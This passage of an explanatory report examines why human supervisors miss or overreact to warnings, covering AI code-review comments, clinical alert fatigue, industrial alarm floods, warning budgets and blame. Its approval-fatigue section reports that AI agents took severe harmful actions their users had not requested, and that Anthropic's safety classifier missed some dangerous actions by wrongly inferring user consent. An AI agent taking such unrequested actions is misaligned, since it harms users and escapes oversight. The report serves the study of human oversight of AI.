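A list can also leave it unclear who should act, whereas a comment on a proposed change goes to the person making it. Facebook's experience doesn't show how much each factor contributed. The two groups of findings may also have differed, since a list of faults in existing code can include some that have caused no trouble for years. But that alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 70 percentage points.

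Lateness and overload can reinforce each other. Facebook's *Fix Fast* (2021) explains that after a change joins the main body of code, engineers usually receive warnings about it through the company's task system. One engineer can easily have hundreds of tasks waiting there, and less important warnings can hide an urgent one. An organisation that collects warnings into a weekly list to reduce interruptions may therefore find that nobody acts on the list.

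Warnings can also come too early. In a study by Newton and colleagues, some alerts appeared as soon as doctors opened a patient's chart. One doctor had opened the chart for something else, so they dismissed reminders to update the patient's resuscitation plan. The reminders might have worked better if they had appeared while the doctor was reviewing the patient's overall care.

The best time for a warning is usually just before the supervisor makes the decision it could change. If an agent is about to delete files, that is before the command runs. A fault in new code is best raised during review, and a pattern across a month of agent runs may be best raised at a planning meeting. Interrupting the supervisor's other work is justified only when the danger is urgent.

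### How often developers act on AI review comments

Good timing alone doesn't ensure that developers act on a warning. AI review tools comment while a change is still open, yet Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, found that developers ignored most of their comments. The study covered 4,486 comments from four AI tools and 1,166 from human reviewers in the same 51 projects. A language model judged whether later changes addressed each comment, and its judgments mostly agreed with those of human raters on a sample. Developers acted on 60% of the human comments and between 0.9% and 19.2% of the AI comments, depending on the tool.

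The tools that reviewed whole files did worst. After 87% of their comments, nobody changed the file again before the project accepted the code, compared with 8% after human comments. The gap may partly reflect human reviewers' authority, since they can often refuse to approve a change until someone deals with a comment. The AI comments were also often vague, and they came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation models, which are now far out of date.

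Developers seemed more willing to act when they had asked for the review. With one tool, they acted on 12.8% of the specific suggestions they had requested and 6.8% of those that arrived automatically. With another, the figures were 22.2% and 0.5%, but the 22.2% was only four comments out of 18. Across all four tools, the difference was not statistically significant. Developers may also ask for help mainly with changes they are unsure about, so the request itself may not have made them more receptive.

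More recent figures look much better. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues studied 54,713 comments by three AI agents in 341 projects for *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) and report that people resolved most of them. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) reports a similarly high rate at one company. But these two studies and the research on CodeRabbit by Lin and colleagues all define acting on a comment differently.

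| Comments | What counted as acting | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Four AI tools, Sun and colleagues | Later code changes dealt with the comment | 0.9% to 19.2% |
| Human reviewers, Sun and colleagues | Later code changes dealt with the comment | 60% |
| CodeRabbit, Lin and colleagues | A developer who replied accepted it | 36.4% |
| One company's bot, *Automated Code Review In Practice* | Developers accepted and implemented it | 73.8% |
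| Three AI agents, Cynthia and colleagues | Someone marked the discussion as resolved | 54.8% to 72.9% |

A developer can mark a discussion as resolved with one click, without changing anything. Developers also sometimes accept a comment but leave the discussion open. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions that remained open and found that the developer had accepted the comment in 114 of them and postponed the work in another 25. The rise between 2025 and 2026 therefore can't show how much better the tools became, although the models behind them certainly improved.

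In *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, Alenezi (2026) tested a related shortcut, which treats a comment as settled once the line it refers to has changed. In simulated program histories, this counted a fault as resolved in 72.9% of the cases where it was still present. (The match with the highest figure from Cynthia and colleagues is a coincidence.) The programs were small and artificial, so the result shows how the shortcut can fail but doesn't measure how often it fails in practice. To find out whether its developers act on AI comments, an organisation should check a sample of the code.

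Acting on comments also takes time. At the company in *Automated Code Review In Practice*, the average time to close a proposed change rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes after the bot arrived. The effect varied, and in one project the time fell from about six hours to three. Developers made 88 updates after the bot commented but before a human reviewer did, which suggests that early AI comments can save human reviewers some work.

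### Workload and repeated reminders

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tried to separate overload from habituation as causes of alert fatigue. They analysed three and a half years of records from 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York City. The clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

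Clinicians who received more reminders per visit accepted a smaller share of them. Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% relative reduction in the acceptance rate (95% confidence interval 18% to 40%). If the association were causal, a clinician who accepted 20% of three reminders per visit would accept 14% of four, so the average number accepted per visit would fall slightly, from 0.6 to 0.56.

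But the study compared clinicians with one another and did not vary the number of reminders, so clinicians with more reminders may have had sicker patients or less useful reminders. In one contrary result, clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more of their reminders, perhaps because their patients took more medicines.

Neither the number of patients nor the number of visits per year was clearly associated with acceptance. Annual totals don't show whether the waiting room was full when a particular reminder appeared, so being busy could still affect acceptance. Ancker and colleagues cite more direct evidence of overload from a study of alerts about the blood thinner warfarin, in which the only factor associated with inappropriate dismissals was the number of less important alerts that appeared at the same time. They also cite a randomised trial of public-health messages,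 in which each extra message per week cut the odds that recipients remembered a message's content by 41%.

Clinicians' acceptance rate for reminders was also 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share that were repeats. A repeat was a warning that the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. Repeats made up about a quarter of the typical clinician's reminders and nearly a third of the drug alerts. After dismissing a warning once, clinicians dismissed 87.9% of its repeats if it was a reminder and 99.9% if it was a drug alert.

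Repeats could reduce acceptance through any of the three causes, since they take time, look familiar and often contain nothing new. Ancker and colleagues tested for habituation separately by tracking acceptance of six new reminders for at least six months. Only one, a flu vaccination reminder, had an early rise in acceptance followed by a fall, probably because more patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. Six reminders are too few to rule out habituation, and the clinicians were already used to thousands of others in the same format. In another study that the paper cites, responses to clinical trial recruitment alerts fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

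Some repeats are still necessary, because a decision can become wrong when circumstances change. Alenezi proposes recording the evidence for each decision that a fault is fixed, then checking again only when someone changes a part of the program that the evidence depends on. In simulations, this method caught 80.4% of the faults that came back after a repair and ran 34% fewer tests than checking every new version would. A method that stopped checking after the first successful repair caught none of them. In the survey behind *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, 34% of developers already used AI to check whether code authors had dealt with earlier comments.

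The same principle would suit dismissed warnings. If a doctor dismisses an alert about a drug's effect on the kidneys because the patient's results are stable, the system could stay silent until a new blood test shows a decline. It should then show what has changed ("kidney function has fallen by a third since you last reviewed this"), so the doctor can see why the alert is back.

### Whether tired managers reject more warnings

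Mental depletion may also affect how a supervisor responds to a warning. *When Are They More Likely to Listen?* (Li, 2017) reports two studies of it, which Li and colleagues published as a journal article in 2019. The studies are based on the idea that managers find criticism unpleasant and need self-control to consider it properly. According to ego-depletion theory, self-control draws on a limited supply of mental energy, so managers who have used theirs up should reject more concerns.

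In the first study, 62 managers in China answered a short survey on each of ten working days. They reported how drained they felt and how they had responded to a concern or suggestion from an employee, giving 205 cases in total. Endorsement was 0.17 points lower for each extra point of depletion, with both measured on six-point scales. The managers usually rated their depletion after hearing the employee, so a difficult conversation could have caused the tiredness.

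The second study was an experiment with 198 managers in Brazil. Half had to describe their working day without using the letters N and O, which is very hard in Portuguese, and the rest had to avoid X and Z. They then imagined running an airline whose maintenance specialist questioned their plan. Managers who had done the harder task reported putting less effort into considering the concern, and their endorsement of it was about a third of a point lower on a seven-point scale. Lower effort reduced endorsement when the specialist was a recent graduate, but not when the specialist had 15 years' experience.

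The theory behind this work has not held up well. Hagger and colleagues (2016) repeated a standard depletion experiment in 23 laboratories, with more than 2,000 participants, and found an effect close to zero. Vohs and colleagues (2021) ran further tests in 36 laboratories and also found very little effect. Li's experiment used a similar task, and its manipulation check confirmed only that the writing task was hard, not that it had drained the managers' self-control.

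Supervisors may still respond worse at the end of a long day for other reasons, such as lack of sleep or a deadline. An organisation can check for this by comparing its records of responses to similar warnings at different times of day. Without evidence that responses get worse late in the day, it has little reason to hold back a warning until the supervisor has rested, especially since the delay has its own drawbacks.

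### Approval fatigue

Requests for approval combine all three causes, since they are frequent, look alike and rarely concern anything dangerous. When people stop paying close attention to what they approve, Anthropic calls it "approval fatigue." Users of Claude Code approve nearly all requests to run individual commands. In June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with approval prompts switched off.

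In the company's experiment, paid testers refused only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. A research vendor had recruited them for what it called a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Each dangerous command appeared partway through a session and never ran.

Anthropic also gave the same 1,053 commands to auto mode, an AI classifier that decides whether an agent's action can go ahead. Auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%).

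| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

Adding the testers' decisions to the classifier's would have caught only six more dangerous commands.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The drop looks like fatigue, but fatigue can't explain most of the failures, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even at the start. At the early rate, testers would have refused about 180 commands instead of 143. Many testers may have learned to click through approvals long before the study, or assumed that nothing in a test environment could do much harm. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers had seen 50 requests, or whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point in the session.

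Anthropic has an interest in the result because it sells the agent, and it says that business users who adopted auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. The experiment also favoured the classifier in some ways. The commands were obviously dangerous, and the comparison doesn't include false alarms, so a system that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic's earlier tests suggest that false alarms are rare, since the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents. But it also missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that agents had really attempted, usually because it recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action.

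Data from real use agree with the experiment. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These data are less conclusive than the experiment because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work, and because an AI model graded the harm.

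Users reject plans far more often (39%) than individual commands (3%). A plan arrives before the work begins, when changing course is easy, and it concerns something the user cares about. This supports the case for good timing, but the gap doesn't measure how much better people spot danger in plans. They may reject a safe plan because they prefer a different design, and more plans than commands may need changing.

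A sensible compromise would be to ask a person to approve the plan and the few irreversible steps, and leave routine commands to an automated check. Auto mode does part of this. When it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue, and after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session, it goes back to asking the user. Anthropic still recommends that people review actions themselves when an agent makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

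### Alarm floods in industry

Operators of refineries and power stations had too many warnings long before AI. Two widely used documents that set limits on alarms are EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of industrial equipment users, and ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation. Both treat an average of about one alarm every ten minutes per operator as likely to be acceptable, and about one every five minutes as close to the most an operator can manage. These rates equal roughly 150 and 300 alarms in 24 hours.

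An average alarm rate can hide an alarm flood, in which one fault sets off many alarms within a few minutes. Under ISA-18.2, more than ten alarms in ten minutes is a sign of a flood. Every alarm in a flood may be correct, so better accuracy won't prevent the flood.

An excessive number of alarms contributed to the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. According to HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary from Britain's workplace safety regulator, a control valve was shut when the control system showed it as open. Chemical Processing's *Lessons Learned From 1994 Texaco Refinery Explosion* explains that operators therefore kept pumping liquid into a vessel it could not leave, while alarms scrolled continuously down their screens. The regulator found that the number of alarms made the operators' response less effective.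 Their displays also gave them no overview of the process, and they tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

IChemE, a professional body for chemical engineers, concludes that a plant should have no more alarms than its operator can effectively monitor. It also recommends documenting the response each alarm requires, and if an alarm requires none, it shouldn't interrupt anyone.

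AI agents could cause a flood of warnings in much the same way. If a shared tool starts returning wrong data, 200 agent runs may go wrong within minutes, and the monitor may send 200 correct warnings. A single warning with the number of runs, the tool they share and a link to the details would be more useful. However, grouping risks putting an unrelated problem in the wrong group, so warnings about payments or customer records should stay separate, even if they arrive at the same time as the others.

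The company should also decide in advance when to pause groups of agents. For example, a rule could pause all agents using the same tool after 20 warnings in ten minutes, so the supervisor wouldn't have to make that decision while handling a large number of warnings.

### A daily warning budget

Industrial limits don't transfer directly to AI warnings, because a supervisor who needs 15 minutes to check each warning can't handle one every ten minutes. An organisation can calculate its own limit from the time it has. The time available each day is

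staff × minutes each person can spend × (1 − share held in reserve)

and the time required is

(warnings × minutes per check) + (true warnings × minutes to deal with each one)

Suppose the company with 10,000 agent runs a day has three developers who can each spend four hours a day on warnings, or 720 minutes in total. Holding back a quarter of that for busy days leaves a budget of 540 minutes. If dealing with a true warning takes ten minutes after the check, the two settings from the earlier example would need the following amounts of time.

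| Monitor | Warnings per day | True warnings | Minutes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, 15-minute checks | 85 | 35 | 1,625 |
| Strict, 2-minute checks | 85 | 35 | 520 |
| Sensitive, 2-minute checks | 543 | 45 | 1,536 |
| Sensitive with a second automated check, then 2-minute checks | about 63 | about 40 | about 526 |

With 15-minute checks, even the strict setting needs three times the budget. The company could hire six more developers, or it could put the relevant evidence in each warning so that a check takes two minutes.

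The last row uses figures from Anthropic's two-stage classifier. The quick first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding a slower second stage cut the false alarms to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. The second stage therefore passed on about 5% of the false alarms and 89% of the true ones. If a second check worked as well on the sensitive monitor's warnings, the developers would see about 40 true warnings a day instead of the strict setting's 35, for almost the same effort. This estimate is rough because the miss rates come from only 52 dangerous actions and the developers' monitor may make different mistakes.

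The company should measure how long checks take, including the time people need to get back to their other work. It should repeat the measurement because the attention people give to reviews can change quickly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source projects for AI research and development. By June 2026, human reviewers were writing 36% as many comments per 1,000 lines on AI-assisted changes as they had on changes in early 2024, and 46% as many on other changes. Fewer comments don't necessarily mean worse reviews, but a 2024 estimate of review time would probably be wrong today.

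If the warnings still exceed the budget, the company has to choose which ones people see. It can rank them by the expected loss that each minute of checking would prevent. A warning that takes 15 minutes to check and has a 40% chance of preventing a $500 loss is worth about $13 a minute. One that takes 20 minutes and has a 5% chance of preventing a $50,000 loss is worth $125 a minute, so it should come first even though it is probably false.

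For the remaining warnings, the system can pause the affected runs or hold the less urgent warnings for a quieter day. Sending them all would leave the choice to whichever supervisor is busiest, who may start at the top of the list and stop when time runs out. Counting the unopened warnings at the end of each day helps check the calculation. If the number keeps growing for a week, either the estimate of review time is too low or the developers have less than four hours to spare.

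## Settling who answers for the response

A supervisor may receive a clear warning from a system they trust, have time to check it, and still ignore it because they would lose something by acting. Another may act on a warning they believe is false because they fear blame if it turns out to be true. Both can happen more easily when nobody has settled who decides.

### When a supervisor's interests differ from the organisation's

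The cost rule for checking a warning, p × L > C, also applies to stronger responses such as halting a release. L is then the loss that halting would prevent and C is the cost of the delay, so the organisation should halt when p, the chance of a real problem, is higher than C divided by L. But supervisors also face personal consequences, and weighing those may lead to a very different decision.

Suppose a monitor warns that an AI agent has put a serious fault into a program due for release tomorrow. These invented figures show how the company and two managers might see the choice.

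| | Cost of halting | Cost of ignoring a correct warning | Halts if the chance of a fault is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | $10,000 | $200,000 | 5% |
| A manager who fears blame | $500 | $50,000 | 1% |
| A manager who promised the release date | $15,000 | $20,000 | 75% |

The fearful manager has little to lose from a delay but could lose their job over a fault, so they will halt releases that should go ahead if only 2% of the monitor's warnings are correct. The manager who promised the date would lose a bonus over a delay, and expects to share the blame for a fault with everyone else who approved the release. If 41% of the warnings are correct, this manager will ignore some that the company should act on.

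Conclusive evidence would persuade both managers by raising the chance of a fault above 75%, but the manager who promised the date has little reason to look for it. Few people work out their interests this precisely, and many put the organisation's interests first, but the example shows why a better monitor or clearer wording may not be enough.

### Why project leaders ignore bad news

Researchers use the term "deaf effect" when a project's leaders carry on despite a report that it is in serious trouble. Keil and Robey coined the term in 2001 after studying auditors whose reports had not led organisations to act, according to *A Study of the Nature of the Deaf Effect Response* (Cuellar, 2007). The deaf effect contributes to escalation of commitment, or putting more money or effort into a failing course of action. *Nudging with Descriptive Social Norms* estimates that this happens in 30% to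 40% of IT projects.

Suppose a company has spent $3 million on a new system that needs another $1 million to finish and will be worth $1.5 million if it works. A credible warning then lowers the estimated chance of success from 90% to 50%, and the system's expected value from $1.35 million to $0.75 million. The company should stop, because the remaining cost is now higher than the expected value. The $3 million shouldn't affect the decision, since the company can't get it back. But stopping would require the leader who asked for that money to admit that it was wasted, perhaps in front of colleagues.

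In *The Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting in Information Systems Projects*, Cuellar, Keil and Johnson (2006) studied what makes leaders listen by having people play a decision-maker who receives bad news from an auditor. Participants saw the report as more relevant when the auditor was credible, and those who saw it as relevant were more willing to change course. The auditor's gender also affected how relevant the report seemed.

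Cuellar describes another role-playing experiment, in which 105 undergraduates led a project with serious reported problems and had to decide whether to launch the system or hold it back for more testing. How relevant they found the report depended on the reporter's credibility, whether reporting problems was the reporter's job, and how risky the project seemed. Leaders may therefore accept that a warning is accurate and still carry on because they think it has little bearing on their decision. In *An Examination of the Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting*, Cuellar (2009) adds that leaders are more likely to ignore bad news when they overestimate their control over the project or see the workplace as highly political. In *The Role of a Bad News Reporter in Information Technology Project Escalation*, Lee, Cuellar and colleagues (2014) found that men saw less risk than women and were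 more likely to carry on.

People's relationship with the messenger also affects how they respond to a warning. Nuijten, Keil and Commandeur (2016), in *Collaborative Partner or Opponent*, report two experiments in which people who saw the messenger as a partner rather than an opponent found the warning more relevant, thought the project riskier and were less willing to continue. The difference was larger among people who felt they had a lot of control over the project, and smaller when the researchers described the options in terms of the project's potential losses rather than gains. *Nudging with Descriptive Social Norms* similarly found that telling leaders what others in their position do was more effective when the message came from a partner.

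Participants in these experiments had no real project to protect, so the results may understate how strongly people resist bad news about their own work. The messengers were also human. If the findings carry over to AI monitors, a team would probably be more receptive to warnings from a monitor it chose than from one an audit department imposed on it. A warning should name the decision it affects ("this fault will reach customers if you release tomorrow") so that its relevance is obvious.

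A manager who dismisses a warning can become committed to that decision. Having told colleagues that the warning was false, the manager will look careless if a later one about the same fault turns out to be true. It may therefore be better to send a repeated warning with new evidence to someone who didn't dismiss the original.

### What happens when a company calls its AI an employee

Some companies now give AI agents names, job titles and a place on the organisation chart. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, and 23% said their organisation listed AI agents on its charts. The researchers then tested experimentally whether such labels change how carefully managers check the agents' work.

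Managers had 20 minutes to review up to five job descriptions or budget documents containing deliberate errors. They were told that the drafts came from an AI tool they had used, from an AI employee called ALEX-3 who reported to them, or from a human employee called Alex. The documents were otherwise the same. Among the 813 managers analyzed, the labels had no significant average effect on any main outcome.

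The labels did affect managers whose organisations already listed AI agents on their charts. The figures in the last column combine the average for the "AI tool" group with the estimated effect of the "AI employee" label.

| Managers at organisations that list AI agents | "AI tool" | "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| Score for finding errors, from 0 to 1 | 0.44 | about 0.37 |
| Asked for further review when it could cost them money | 50% | about 72% |
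| Share of responsibility they gave themselves | 51% | about 42% |
| Share of responsibility they gave the AI | 19% | about 27% |

The "AI employee" label reduced the error-finding score by about 16% and raised requests for further review by 44%. The score combines the share of errors that managers found with the share of their objections that were right, and both fell. HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* reports the same 16% drop from a July 2026 version of the paper. Wiles told HCAMag that people who make a mistake in a spreadsheet blame themselves, but if they called the spreadsheet Steve, they might start to think that Steve had made it. In *Adding AI to the Org Chart*, Krass describes a manager whose colleagues already ask why Kevin, their AI agent, made a mistake.

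The extra requests for review may have been reasonable, because the experiment rewarded managers for asking when they had found fewer than half the errors, and those who checked less carefully had more reason to ask. In the control group, 98% asked for further review when it was free, but only 45% did when an unnecessary request would cost them money. An organisation that charges a team for every investigation can expect the team to request fewer, and to skip some that the organisation needs.

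The subgroup result needs confirmation. If the 23% share held among those who finished, only about 60 managers in each group came from organisations that listed AI agents. The researchers assigned the labels at random, but they couldn't randomise which organisations listed agents on their charts, so something else about those organisations may explain why the label mattered there. Differences in size, industry and AI use did not produce the same pattern. The experiment also tested how people review an AI's work, not how they respond to its warnings. A supervisor who feels less responsible for an agent might well ignore warnings about it, but the experiment doesn't show this.

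Supervisors who feel less responsible may still get most of the blame. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) concludes that people hold an employee more responsible for a bad outcome when the employee works with an AI. It recommends deciding in advance who can override the AI and how to escalate a concern, because an organisation can't discipline an AI.

### How jurors judge radiologists who overrule an AI

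Medicine provides the clearest evidence on blame for ignoring a warning. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in two imaginary lawsuits. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. The share of jurors who sided with the patient depended on what the AI had found.

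| What jurors learned about the AI | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because the case involved no AI | Just over 56% |
| It also missed the bleeding | 50% |
| It also missed the bleeding, and jurors learned how often its "all clear" results are wrong | About 33% |
| It found the bleeding | Nearly 75% |

Jurors blamed the radiologist more for the same mistake when the radiologist had overruled a correct warning from the AI.

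This can push doctors towards acting on every flag. A doctor who orders another scan after a false alarm loses little, since the patient has the worry and somebody else usually pays. But a doctor who wrongly dismisses a flag may be sued, and that fear may lead doctors to act like the manager who halted a release at a 1% chance of a fault. Grayson Baird, who worked on the study, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that radiologists may feel "the cost of disagreeing with it is too high". *Explainability matters* (2025) makes the related argument that AI systems that don't show their reasoning give doctors an incentive to comply, however accurate the systems are.

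The jurors considered only cases where the radiologist missed a real problem, so the experiment can't show how they would judge a doctor who harmed someone by acting on a false alarm. They also read short summaries, without the expert witnesses and group discussion of a real trial.

A 2026 experiment by members of the same team suggests that a careful process can reduce the blame. The 282 participants judged a radiologist who had dismissed an AI's correct warning of a brain bleed. Nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in their duty when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it before seeing the AI's result. Reading the scan first may also improve the decision, but the experiment measured only blame, and the radiologist was wrong in both cases. According to the health-care publication AJMC (2026),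 nobody yet knows whether reading the scan twice would reduce blame when the AI also misses the problem.

Blame also depends on what the AI recommends. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians about a doctor choosing a chemotherapy dose. The patient was harmed in every case. When the AI had recommended the standard dose, US adults rated the reasonableness of the doctor's decision 5.45 out of 7 if the doctor followed the advice and 4.74 if the doctor rejected it. German physicians, from whom German courts draw their expert witnesses, gave ratings of 6.03 and 5.31.

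When the AI recommended a non-standard dose, US adults rated accepting and rejecting it similarly (5.16 and 5.03). So the pressure to comply seems strongest when a warning agrees with accepted practice, as many drug alerts do, and doctors may risk less by rejecting an unusual suggestion.

More liability doesn't always mean more compliance. In a theoretical model, *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) finds that doctors may use AI too little when liability is moderate, because they worry about being sued. They may use it too much when liability is high, because the threat of lawsuits leads the developer to make the AI more accurate.

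### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge attack

Either reporting someone to the police or choosing not to can cause serious harm. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then an educational assistant and five students at her former school, and then herself. OpenAI acknowledges that it had flagged, reviewed and banned her ChatGPT account the previous June without telling the police.

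Other claims come from lawsuits, and no court has ruled on whether they are true. Families of seven victims sued in April. Bond reports that people who were at the school filed 30 more complaints in September, alleging that OpenAI's global affairs team blocked a police referral. British Columbia then sued too. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026), the province draws on newspaper reporting and whistleblowers to allege that safety staff recommended contacting the police and that company leaders did not act. The province also alleges that the attacker kept using ChatGPT through another account.

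OpenAI denies that its global affairs team blocked a referral, and says the account did not meet its threshold for notifying the authorities. In September, its lawyers argued that any case belonged in British Columbia, as Proctor (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*. In December, a U.S. judge ordered that the attacker's conversations be made public, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

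Days later, OpenAI again asked for the lawsuits to be dismissed. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report, the company argues that it has no legal duty to warn the police, unlike a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had refused the attacker's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. Those figures describe the chatbot's replies and don't show whether staff should have called the police.

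The lawsuits' and OpenAI's explanations call for different remedies. If the lawsuits are right, people who had read the conversations wanted to call the police, and others with different concerns overruled them, which is a problem of authority. If OpenAI is right, either its staff applied a threshold that was too strict for this case or no reasonable threshold would have caught it, and the question is where to set the threshold.

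Knowing what happened also makes it easy to overestimate how clear the danger was. Suppose, to use invented figures, that reviewers see 1,000 similar accounts a year and two of the users later attack someone. Reporting all 1,000 might help stop both attacks, but it would also send the police to 998 people who would not have hurt anyone. That may be worthwhile, depending on what the police do when they arrive.

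### A cancelled gun alert in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, an AI system that scans security cameras for guns flagged a 16-year-old student who had been holding a bag of crisps outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. The school district's security staff reviewed the alert, found no weapon and cancelled it. The principal, who said she had not immediately realised the alert had been cancelled, reported it to the school's police officer, who called for support. Police officers then handcuffed and searched the student and found no gun. Omnilert, which makes the system, said the process had worked as intended.

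The reviewers made the right decision, but it didn't protect the student because other people could still act on the original alert. The principal's response is understandable. Anyone who ignores a real gun at a school risks children's lives and will probably get the blame, so even a small chance of one seems to justify a call. But sending armed police to confront a teenager is dangerous too, and the reviewers had already found the AI's mistake.

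Both organisations had people review the AI's warning, so requiring human review would not have prevented either outcome. In Baltimore County, everyone who had received the alert also needed to receive the cancellation and know whether it was an instruction to stop or another opinion. An organisation can test this by sending out an alert in a drill, cancelling it a minute later and checking who is still responding.

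### What Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include some of those used in hiring, policing and medical devices. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people who do so must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong
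- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
- interrupt the system and bring it safely to a stop.

Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on such an identification until at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it, although the law allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

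The Act originally applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone that date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

Article 14 lets overseers disregard an AI's output, but it doesn't specify when they should do so or who answers for a wrong dismissal. Many AI monitors, such as one that checks programming agents, will probably fall outside the high-risk category that the article covers. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* adds that a law can guarantee somebody the chance to intervene but not that they will know when to, especially if they have lost practice because the AI now does the work. An organisation therefore has to write its own rules.

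### Rules to agree before a warning arrives

For the company that monitors 10,000 agent runs a day, the rules might look like this.

> The developer who started a run owns its warnings. If the developer doesn't respond within ten minutes, the engineer on call takes over. A warning about customer records or payments pauses the run automatically. The owner may act on it alone, but may dismiss it only if a second engineer agrees after reading the evidence without seeing the owner's view. If they disagree, the run stays paused until the head of operations decides. Both record what they checked and found. A cancellation goes to everyone who received the warning, and nobody may act on a cancelled warning without new evidence.

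Wiles recommends that each AI agent have a named owner who answers for its mistakes. The owner also needs the authority to stop the agent, or the organisation has only chosen somebody to blame. The obvious owner may have the most to lose from acting on a warning, like the manager who had promised a release date. The organisation can still use that person's knowledge, but it shouldn't let them dismiss a serious warning alone.

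Companies should put their threshold for escalation in writing. The company in the release example should halt at a 5% chance of a fault, but few supervisors can estimate a chance that precisely, so the written rule should use facts they can check, such as whether an agent has changed customer records without permission. The rule should also name who can overrule a recommendation to escalate and require that person to sign the decision.

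A written rule can reduce the fear of blame if the organisation stands by people who follow it. In *It's still 100% on me* (2026), several doctors wanted to know that their hospital would back them if an AI's advice followed hospital policy but differed from professional guidelines. The organisation should promise to judge decisions by what the supervisor could have known at the time, including when a dismissed warning turns out to be right.

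When a supervisor dismisses a warning, a short note such as "compared the folder with last night's backup, nothing missing" shows a later reviewer what the supervisor knew. But people may avoid writing notes that could be used against them. One doctor interviewed for *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) worried that recording whether they had accepted or rejected an AI's recommendation could affect their legal liability. If only dismissals need a reason, supervisors may also act on doubtful warnings just to avoid the paperwork. Asking for an equally short note for either decision removes that incentive.

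Under the original wording in the earlier example, supervisors dismissed 49 of the strict monitor's 85 daily warnings, and 14 of those 49 were true. Suppose an equally accurate colleague also read all 49, and the company acted whenever either person thought it should. The company would catch about eight more real problems a day, but it would also intervene needlessly ten or eleven more times. The benefit would be smaller if both readers tended to make the same mistakes.

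A second reader can also make the owner less careful, as may have happened with the managers who found fewer errors but asked for more reviews. The owner should therefore record a decision before the colleague gives theirs. Second readings of all 49 dismissals, at 15 minutes each, would take about 12 hours a day. If five of them concerned customer records or payments, reading only those would take an hour and a quarter.

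## Keeping the channel working: feedback, coaching and removing bad warnings

At Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi, clinical officers had the final say over any advice from AI Consult, the tool that the Kenyan trial later tested there. In the first month after Penda introduced a new version in 2025, the tool's most serious warnings seemed to make almost no difference to what the officers did.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda responded. The study followed 106 clinicians at 15 clinics from 30 January to 18 April 2025. It reports a total of 39,849 visits, although the two groups it compares add up to 39,579. OpenAI, whose model ran the tool, paid for the study and took part in the analysis. Many of the authors work for Penda, so both organisations had an interest in a good result.

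### The "left in red" rate

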